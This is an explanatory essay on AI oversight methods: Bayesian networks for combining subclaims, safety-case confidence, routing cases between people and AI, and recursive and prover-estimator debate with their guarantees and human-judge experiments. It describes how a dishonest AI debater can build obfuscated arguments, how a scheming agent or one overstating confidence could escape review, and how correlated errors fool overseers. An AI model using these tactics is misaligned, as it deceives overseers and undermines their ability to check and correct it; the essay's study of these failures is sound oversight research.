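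Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points overall. If the effects in the main table stayed the same for a weaker AI, explanations would do more good than harm as long as the AI was right more than 44% of the time. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a set level, and estimate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them. That policy depends on calibration, since overseers would still see an overconfident AI's explanations when it was wrong.

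## Leaving the arithmetic to software

Many of the errors described so far come from combining numbers by intuition. An overseer could avoid these errors by judging the subclaims and letting a program combine them. Given 90%, 80%, 85% and 90% for the software update, a program would not average them by mistake, but it also would not detect a missing subclaim or a wrong probability.

### From structure to answer

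The procedure has five steps:

1. The overseer settles the subclaims, and the rule that links them to the conclusion, before looking at any probabilities.
2. The overseer records which subclaims affect one another, and any cause that several of them share.
3. The overseer enters a probability for each subclaim, conditional on whatever it depends on.
4. The program calculates the probability of the conclusion.
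5. The overseer changes the inputs one at a time to find out which of them could reverse the decision.

A common tool for this is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. Every node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

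Suppose the AI got all four of its probabilities for the software update from trials on a test server. If the server doesn't match the live system, all four subclaims become doubtful at once. The overseer can add a node for the server, with an 80% chance that it matches, and draw an arrow from it to each subclaim. In this model, the subclaims are independent once we know whether the server matches.

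| Subclaim | If the server matches (80%) | If it doesn't (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets its specification | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| Compatible with other programs | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Opens no security hole | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| Easy to reverse | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| All four | 82% | 6% | 67% |

The overall probabilities of the subclaims are the same as before, but the answer is 67% instead of 55%. The network also shows that the most useful thing to check is whether the server matches. If the overseer confirms that it does, the answer rises to 82% and they can approve the update, but if it doesn't, the answer drops to 6%.

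The sensitivity check in the fifth step gives different results for the two calculations. In the simple product, the answer would rise only to 69% even if compatibility were certain, so no single correction could justify approval. In the network, the answer reaches 75% if the chance that the server matches is about 91% instead of 80%.

Networks can also handle evidence that changes the meaning of earlier evidence. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a swimmer who takes a drug test. About 1% of swimmers use banned drugs, and the test is positive for 95% of users and 2% of non-users. A positive first sample raises the probability that the swimmer cheated from 1% to 32%, and a positive second sample raises it to 96%. The swimmer's doctor then confirms that the swimmer took an approved medicine that can trigger the test. The probability falls to 49%, because the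 medicine could explain both results. A person working without software could easily keep treating the two positive samples as separate evidence.

### Errors that the program passes on

Suppose 90%, 80%, 85% and 90% are the right probabilities for the four subclaims, but the AI overstates each by five percentage points. The program multiplies 95%, 85%, 90% and 95% and reports 69% instead of 55%. The overseer would still reject the update, but only just. The linked probabilities from the first section give 69%. Overstating each of those by three points would raise the result to 79%, and the overseer would wrongly approve the update.

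For small errors, the proportional error in a product is roughly the sum of the proportional errors in its parts:

ΔP / P ≈ Δp₁/p₁ + Δp₂/p₂ + … + Δpₙ/pₙ.

The proportional errors in the four subclaims add up to about 23%, and 23% of the 55% product is 13 points. The exact error is 14 points because the errors also compound. If the errors were unrelated, some estimates would be too high and others too low, so the errors would partly cancel. Four unrelated errors with a typical size of five points would produce a typical error of about six points in the product. But if one overconfident AI supplied all four numbers, its errors are probably in the same direction, so the overseer should plan for an error closer to 14 points.

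Wrongly assuming independence made the conclusion look too unlikely in the software example, but it can make a conclusion look too likely when the argument relies on backups. Suppose two safeguards each catch 80% of faulty updates. If the safeguards are independent, only 4% of faulty updates get past both. If both depend on the same alarm, 20% do, and a program that assumes independence will report one fifth of the true risk.

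### Tests of software for building networks

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is a program that helps groups with no special training build Bayesian networks. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, funded it. Users explore the problem, choose the variables, draw the arrows between them, enter the probabilities, try out scenarios and write a report. At each stage they work alone before they can see and discuss what others have done. This is a version of the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously and then revise their answers after seeing other people's.

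Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 256 people either to teams that used BARD or to work alone with ordinary office software. Those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods, including natural frequencies, that could solve the problems exactly. Everyone worked on three problems over five weeks. One, "Kernel Error", tested whether people lower the probability of one cause after learning that another occurred, as in the swimmer's case. Another, "Cyberattack", tested whether they could combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Markers gave points for correct answers and for specific observations in the written reasoning.

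| Problem | Teams with BARD | Individuals without BARD | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 7.4 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 18 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 16 |

These differences are very large, at 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. About half the participants in each condition dropped out before the end. The teams were still furthest from full marks on Cyberattack, the problem most like an overseer's task of combining overlapping evidence. People may have missed some points for observations they understood but didn't write down.

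The experiment compared groups that had BARD with individuals who didn't, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of working in a group. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, removed the group features and tested 59 people working alone. On questions that asked directly for probabilities, those with the software earned 48% of the marks and those with a blank document earned 20%. The software users also had 3.5 hours for training, compared with 1.5 for the others.

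The software therefore helps individuals too, but they still lost half the marks on questions that a correctly built network would have answered. The program did the calculations, so many of their mistakes were probably in building the network or reading its results. The problems in both experiments stated the probabilities that people needed, so neither experiment tested whether an overseer can decide if 90% is the right number for a subclaim. Members of the BARD project ran both experiments. IARPA had planned an independent test but ended it early because too many volunteers dropped out.

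### Confidence numbers for safety cases

Safety engineers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety case from the confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA, reviewed such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors usually presented one example in which the answer looked plausible, rather than running controlled experiments or studying past cases. When Graydon and Holloway changed these examples, all 12 proposals they examined gave implausible results, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recount in *Assurance 2.0*. Five of the 12 used Bayesian networks.

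Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, to the fragment of an AI safety case described in the first section. The method separates logic from probability. Assessors first look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt any part of the argument. While a defeater remains unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported, whatever their probabilities. Assessors combine the numbers only after this stage. This protects against calculating a precise probability for a flawed argument, but doesn't make the probabilities more accurate.

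Barrett and colleagues found other problems with the calculation. Three of the subclaims in their fragment were about detecting a new kind of attack, revising the safety case and taking the AI offline. The same staff and budget might support all three, but multiplying their probabilities is only correct if the subclaims are independent. Assessors also get a lower result when they add a claim to make the argument more complete.

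To correct for this, Assurance 2.0 lets assessors multiply the results by a factor they choose, or replace them. An assessor who multiplied the software update's 55% by 1.4 would get 77% and approve the update. Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and suggest limiting them or at least requiring a written justification.

The software also needs probabilities for the individual claims. Barrett and colleagues propose getting them from a Delphi panel of language models instead of human experts, so that outsiders can repeat the assessment. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, though, and Kohli found that a panel of models may be worth only about two independent votes.

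Effort is another obstacle. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) modelled the work needed to put numbers on a safety case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, close to the average for six published cases. A method based on Bayesian networks would require 971 decisions if the user set every value. With sensible defaults for four fifths of the entries, it would require 480 decisions and take about 14 hours. Diemert and Weber's own method was the fastest, at 13 hours, and a third method would take 26.

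These estimates assume that judging each piece of evidence takes five minutes and that each decision about how claims combine takes 30 seconds. Some evidence, such as a signed approval, takes seconds to check, but five minutes seems far too short for judging whether an experiment on an AI model is sound. In most steps, the program would also give every subclaim equal influence on the conclusion by default, without anyone having considered whether that was right.

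Barrett and colleagues still think the exercise is useful, because looking for the numbers can reveal weaknesses in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby think that reliable absolute probabilities may often be unobtainable, and recommend the method mainly for less critical systems.

### Sound findings that add up to false confidence

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the problem of shared errors to AI safety research. All four researchers work at AISI, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the 2019 appeal to social scientists. They consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next generation of agents is safe. People or agents then combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal).

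The assessment could be badly wrong even if the researching agents aren't scheming and each finding is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the new agent isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how agents behave, an error in that theory would undermine them all.

Some illustrative numbers give a sense of how large the effect could be. Suppose the prior probability of scheming is 50%, and each paper doubles the odds against it if the theory is right. Ten independent papers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a 0.1% probability of scheming. Now suppose that, after reading the papers, the overseer still sees a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers say nothing about scheming. The probability becomes

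0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%,

which is about 50 times as high. More papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the theory is wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such links. Agents may share training data and internal parameters, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods and assumptions. Some links are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others don't show up when an overseer compares findings two at a time. If two fair coins are tossed, for example, any two of the claims "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the coins match" are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 12.5% chance that all the claims are true, but the actual chance is 25%.

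The links can also change. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every finding that assumed this was impossible would become doubtful at once. An overseer could try to simplify the task by asking an agent to pick a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's selection.

Scientists have always had to combine related findings, and have often corrected their mistakes through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't safely rely on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead them to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They also argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, lack a satisfactory way to recombine subclaims that are uncertain and linked. They mention that Bayesian networks might help, and propose testing AI agents on sets of related events whose outcomes are known.

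This argument describes what could go wrong but includes no measurement of how strongly real safety findings are linked. The mathematics behind it is sound, though, and tests of language models have already found strongly correlated errors on simpler tasks.

### Sending each case to the person or the AI

If combining a person's judgement with an AI's is so difficult, an organisation could instead let one of them decide each case alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) tested this approach in online fact-checking.

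In the first of two experiments, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from a database based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, could search the web, and then gave their own probability. GPT-4o had no web access, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

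When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, and so was no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than the AI alone. These results suggested letting the AI decide in those cases and sending the rest to a person.

The second experiment tested this policy and four others. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy, for a total of 80,000 judgements. The table also includes the accuracy the AI would have achieved by deciding every case.

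| Who decides | What the person sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| Person | AI's probability | 72.3% |
| Person | One of three averages of the AI's probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI | Not applicable | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise person | Average probability for the person's cases | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise person | AI's probability | 74.9% |

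Dividing the cases worked best. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they decided made almost no difference, since it added little to their judgement where the AI was unsure. Dividing the cases also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting the automated cases as zero.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then calculated that an ideal statistical combination of the participants' and the AI's probabilities would have been right 75.3% of the time, barely better than dividing the cases. On this task, the organisation would lose very little by not combining the estimates.

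They also estimated how the policy would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, by assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the newer model alone was right 86.4% of the time. Sending 14% of the statements to people would raise this to only 86.7%, and letting people decide every case while seeing the AI's probability would lower it to 83.0%. Some of the model's apparent errors came from the database, which the researchers found to be wrong or ambiguous in 12 of 20 cases where the model disagreed with it.

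An overseer of AI systems faces a harder situation than these fact-checkers. The researchers knew which statements were true and could calibrate the AI against them, and a wrong approval counted the same as a wrong rejection. The policy also removes human review when the AI is most confident, so nobody will check a dangerous update if the AI is confidently wrong about it or overstates its confidence to avoid review.

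Random audits can catch some of these failures. Suppose the AI is expected to be right in 98% of the cases it decides alone, but is right in only 90%. If an overseer checks 50 of those cases at random, the chance of finding no errors is 0.5%. Rare failures are much harder to detect. If one case in 1,000 leads to disaster, an audit of 50 cases will miss the problem 95% of the time.

### Overriding the computed total

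There is little direct evidence on whether people override a total that a program has calculated from their own inputs. The closest evidence comes from people who receive a single probability from an AI, and they depart from it often enough to reduce their accuracy. For example, when the fact-checkers saw an AI probability of 81%, they were right 78% of the time, but they would have been right 81% of the time if they had always answered "true". The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment also lost accuracy by overriding their AI.

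The fact-checkers' main problem was that they were too confident in their own judgement. When they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's probability would add only 0.1 points. By contrast, the radiologists in the X-ray experiment mainly gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite.

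People also checked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. Seeing a computed total first may likewise lead an overseer to examine the subclaims less carefully, which is a reason to hide the total until the overseer has finished.

An override can be right, since the program may have the wrong structure or inputs. But an overseer who thinks 55% is too low for the software update should have to change something specific, such as a subclaim's probability or a link between two subclaims, and run the calculation again. The new total will be coherent, and a colleague can check the reason for the change. If the overseer can't find anything to change, they have no good reason to prefer their own figure.

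If overseers never override the total, they can exercise oversight only in the earlier steps, by choosing the subclaims, judging the evidence for each and setting the threshold for approval. If the AI supplies the structure, the links and every probability, and the overseers check none of them, approval depends entirely on the AI. Requiring overseers to estimate the probabilities of some subclaims before seeing the AI's numbers would prevent this, at least for those subclaims.

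## Judging one step of an AI argument at a time

Checking every subclaim of a long argument can take an overseer more time than the AI saves, but checking none leaves the decision to the AI. Some researchers have proposed that the overseer judge only one small step. Fixed rules then turn that judgement into a verdict on the whole argument, or into a reward for the AI systems that argued about it, so the overseer never has to combine probabilities.

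### Rating a step without seeing the rest

Ought, a research organisation, tried this with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An employee read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false (at least 90% likely either way), such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The employee then argued for the claim with a few subclaims and short supporting quotations from the review. A second employee added quotations that undermined each step.

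Each participant rated a step without seeing the other steps. Some saw the subclaims and said how likely the main claim was if they were all true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and said how likely it was to be true. At least four people rated each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if the combined rating of every step was above a cut-off. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with an average of 4.2 steps each.

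This "weakest link" rule avoids multiplication but can't replace it, since the software update would pass with a cut-off of 75%. The rule also becomes stricter as arguments get longer. If raters wrongly reject one sound step in ten, and these mistakes are independent, a sound ten-step argument will pass only 35% of the time.

People who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the best settings, the step-by-step ratings led Ought to accept 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of the verdicts were right. A simpler version, with quotations but no subclaims, was right 65% of the time, and Ought could not tell whether the subclaims had helped.

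These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The 69% result used almost the lowest rating anyone gave each step, with a cut-off of 23%. With the median rating and a cut-off of 75%, accuracy was 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they rated most false claims as more likely true than not.

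Ought also examined the nine false claims that got through under a more ordinary setting. In eight cases, raters did not notice that crucial evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second employee could not point out such gaps because they could reply only with quotations.

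Other mistakes happened because the rest of the review was hidden. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the film's characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. The evidence that they were adults was scattered through the review, which was about 5,000 characters long, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200.

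### Recursive debate

Ought's method requires someone to rate every step, whereas *recursive debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, requires a judgement on only one. An AI system divides its claim into subclaims, and an opposing system picks one to dispute as false. The first system then divides that subclaim, and the two systems repeat this until the remaining question is small enough for a person to answer.

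*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a software update. The opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The AI that wrote the update defends the function by tracing it line by line. The opponent disputes a single line, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). The update's author cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The human judge only has to look up which version the live system runs.

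If each claim has ten subclaims, three rounds of division produce 1,000 small questions, and the judge answers only one. This saves a lot of work, but only if the opponent can tell which subclaim is false.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described in 2020 how judging an argument one step at a time can fail. In debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew contained an error, although neither could find it. Barnes called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

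For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that each range contains no actual factor. The opponent knows that at least one assertion is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, and that may be practically impossible. If only one range contains a factor, a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right. Over three such rounds, the chance of guessing right every time is one in 1,000.

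There is a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that both sides consider 50% likely, then asserts "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A isn't, so exactly one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Splitting each assertion in the same way gives four assertions with one error among them, then eight, so each one looks more plausible with every split.

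An honest argument can also be long and hard to check. A dishonest opponent can say of it, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which", and a judge who samples a few steps will find nothing wrong whether or not the opponent is right.

### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in 2025 in which the opponent doesn't need to find the error. One AI system, the *prover*, makes the argument. The other, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. The first version of their main theorem contained an error, which the enlarged team corrected in July 2026. The corrected protocol works as follows:

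1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer uses those probabilities to draw a random set of true and false answers for the subclaims, and works out whether the claim would be true given those answers.
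5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. When the claim is small enough, a human judge says whether it is true.

The prover scores points by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. At each check, the score is

weight × direction × (result − estimator's probability).

The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The result, 1 for true and 0 for false, comes from the computer's draw in step 4 or from the human judge in step 6. The prover also scores at the start for agreeing with the estimator about the original question. The estimator loses as many points as the prover gains.

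*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a slightly different version, in which the estimator gives each subclaim's probability conditional on the ones before it, and the judge checks in every round whether the probabilities fit together. The conditional probabilities carry the same information as those in step 3, because they multiply to give the probability of any combination. But in the corrected version, a computer rather than the judge does the consistency check, which people do badly.

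#### One fault among ten parts

Suppose the prover claims that an update is safe, divides the update into ten parts, and makes a subclaim for each part that it has no fault. Both systems know from a failed test that exactly one part is faulty, but neither knows which. An honest estimator gives a 0% probability that the update is safe and a 90% probability that any given part has no fault.

If the estimator treats the ten subclaims as independent, their probabilities multiply to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which contradicts its own estimate of 0%. The prover can profit by saying that 0% is too low, because about 35% of the computer's draws will have no faulty part.

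The correct probabilities take account of the earlier answers. The first part is sound with probability 9/10. If it is sound, the fault is in one of the other nine, so the second part is sound with probability 8/9, and so on. If the first nine are all sound, the tenth must be faulty:

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0.

Each part is still 90% likely to be sound when considered alone, but every draw now contains exactly one fault. The prover gains nothing from step 4 and has to pick a part for the human judge. If it says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the part is sound and loses 0.9 when it is faulty, for an average of

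0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also averages zero. The estimator has defeated the false argument without knowing where the fault is.

### Stability and the two guarantees

The protocol works for true claims only if the prover can find a *stable* decomposition, in which small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every error probability ε,

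P(each subclaim's answer is wrong) ≤ ε implies P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε,

however the errors are related. A lower ρ means a more stable decomposition.

For a conjunction of *n* true subclaims, ρ is *n*. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time and no two are wrong together, a ten-part conclusion is wrong 10% of the time. The same sum gives the floor for a conjunction. Arguments that need only a majority can be much more stable. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of the total, must be wrong. If the errors are spread randomly among the favourable studies, each is wrong with probability 1/4 when the conclusion fails, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

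The value of ρ also sets the weights in the scoring. If ρ is 4 and there is one round of division, the weights are 1/16 for agreement on the original question, 1/4 for the computer's check, and 1 for the human judgement. With more rounds, the early weights are even smaller. The weights grow towards the end so that an honest prover who loses points to a lying estimator can win them back when the estimator is finally scored against the truth.

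This arrangement fails when the argument is unstable. Suppose an update has 20 parts, all of them sound, and the prover truthfully says that it is safe. An honest estimator gives a 100% chance that the update is safe and loses 1/16, or 0.0625, because it agrees with the prover. A dishonest estimator can say 0% and pretend that one unknown part is faulty, giving each part a 95% chance of being sound. These numbers are consistent, so it loses nothing to the computer's check. The human judge then confirms that one part is sound, and the estimator loses only 0.05, less than it would have lost by telling the truth.

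With a decomposition that really had a ρ of 4, the estimator couldn't do this. Moving the conclusion from 100% to 0% would require an error of at least 25 percentage points on some subclaim, and the prover would pick that subclaim.

For a debate with *d* rounds of division, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** a prover who can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose decomposition is ρ-stable, can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
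- **Soundness:** for any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can hold its average reward to P(prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a small margin.

The prover may lose when a true claim has only unstable arguments, but it can't reliably gain from false claims, because the soundness guarantee doesn't require stability. Failing to establish a true claim is the better failure for an overseer who fears approving a dangerous update more than delaying a safe one.

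The guarantees apply to average rewards in training and do not ensure a correct verdict in every debate. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on the prover's, so developers would have to keep retraining the estimator as the prover changed. The estimator needs computing power that grows with 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The right probabilities were easy to find in the ten-part example, but in general the proof is practical only when claims are broken into a few subclaims at a time.

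The two systems also need similar knowledge. In the comments on the 2025 summary, Irving wrote that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

### Majority votes and a shared blind spot

The 2025 version included a way to make arguments stable. If each small claim has several independent pieces of evidence, the prover can rest the claim on a majority of them instead of on any single one. This idea goes back to John von Neumann, who used majority votes to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

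Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. With three independent pieces, the majority is wrong if two or three of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

With nine pieces, the probability that the majority is wrong drops to 0.09%. In general, this probability is at most 0.6ⁿ for *n* pieces, so it shrinks exponentially. If an argument has ten independent steps, using nine independent pieces of evidence for each step instead of one raises the probability of the conclusion from 35% to 99%.

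Now suppose that all the evidence for a step depends on one assumption, which is false 10% of the time, and that every piece is wrong when the assumption is false and right otherwise. Each piece still has a 10% error rate, so a judge who checks the pieces one at a time sees nothing unusual. But the majority is now also wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces there are. The effective number of sources is one, and the chance that all ten steps are right is back to 35%.

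A smaller blind spot also sets a limit. In the last column of the table, all the pieces fail together 2% of the time, and the rest of the time their errors are independent. Each piece has a total error rate of 10%.

| Pieces of evidence | Majority wrong: independent errors | Majority wrong: fully shared errors | Majority wrong: 2% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 3.9% |
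| 9 | 0.09% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 2% |

The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* makes the same objection to the 2025 version. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already acknowledged that the prover or judge would need some reason to believe that the evidence was independent, and they asked whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. The experiments on pooling suggest that people often can't tell, or don't react strongly enough when they can. Correlated evidence, which makes multiplying probabilities unreliable, would therefore still be a problem for an overseer who doesn't have to do the multiplication.

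The 2026 revision drops the majority-vote construction, and its definition of stability allows errors to be correlated in any way. The mathematics therefore holds even when errors come from a shared blind spot, but it doesn't help anyone find a stable argument. A prover can still argue that a drug works because most studies found that it does. If all the studies have the same flaw, the judge may confirm every subclaim and still accept a false conclusion, because the rule for inferring from the studies that the drug works was wrong.

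### How much of the problem remains

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 summary, but thought it should change few minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty had always been distinguishing a complicated honest argument from a dishonest one. A protocol can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but then it also rejects honest ones. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples, and found the paper's title "a bit misleading". Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, argued that many people who knew of the problem hadn't realised that it threatened only the usefulness of debate, not its safety, so the result should matter to them.

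Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because the general recipe for constructing them may not work against debaters with realistic knowledge, or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought the honest side in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a new protocol might detect whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there was one.

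Later theory suggests that a cleverer protocol can't easily avoid the stability condition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with an opponent who first checks how sensitive the prover's argument is to errors in its subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a set limit ρ, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving more important ones a higher chance, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

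Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, which is true if at least 50 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so checking one of the 66 at random finds an error at least 17/66 (about 26%) of the time. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and checking one paper at random might find it only 2% of the time. The opponent would object that the second argument is too sensitive.

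With a limit of ρ and *d* rounds, this protocol catches any false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements if each level had 99 papers' worth of subclaims. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and an honest debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the other side does.

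Li and colleagues also prove a limit for every protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions. To be right 95% of the time, such a protocol needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d human answers, where ρ is the lowest sensitivity that the argument allows at each step and d is the number of rounds. For a ρ of 4 and three rounds, the minimum is 58 answers. But if each claim is a conjunction of ten subclaims, the minimum is 900 out of a possible 1,000, so the overseers would have to check nearly everything. Barnes's concern remains for long conjunctions, which would include arguments like the one for the software update if they had many more steps. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores using a single prover with no opponent.

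### Tests with human judges

Researchers have tested simpler kinds of debate, in which a person reads the whole exchange and picks a side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask questions. For comparison, participants also talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and that answer was correct about half the time.

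| Judges | With debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The table shows the share of correct answers before and after a debate or a session with a single adviser. The final difference between the two methods was significant overall and for judges with mainstream views, but not for sceptics. An opposing adviser seems to help mainly by stopping judges from giving up correct answers. When a single adviser argued against a correct answer, about half the judges abandoned it. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions.

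Debate also made the judges' stated confidence more accurate, which matters more for an overseer who has to combine it with other evidence. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so even the judges who had seen a debate did only slightly better than that. They were most overconfident when they stated more than 80% confidence.

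*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement from a lower starting point. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments. They chose scientific and technical topics that few people know about, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

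When AI models replaced the human judge, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Both experiments show that debate is better than a single persuasive adviser, but accuracies of 70% and 58% are far too low for approving risky software. Barnes argues that debate experiments should aim for well-trained judges who reach the right answer very reliably, rather than a significant improvement over a baseline. Liu and colleagues' finding that manipulative arguments shift verdicts is another reason for caution.

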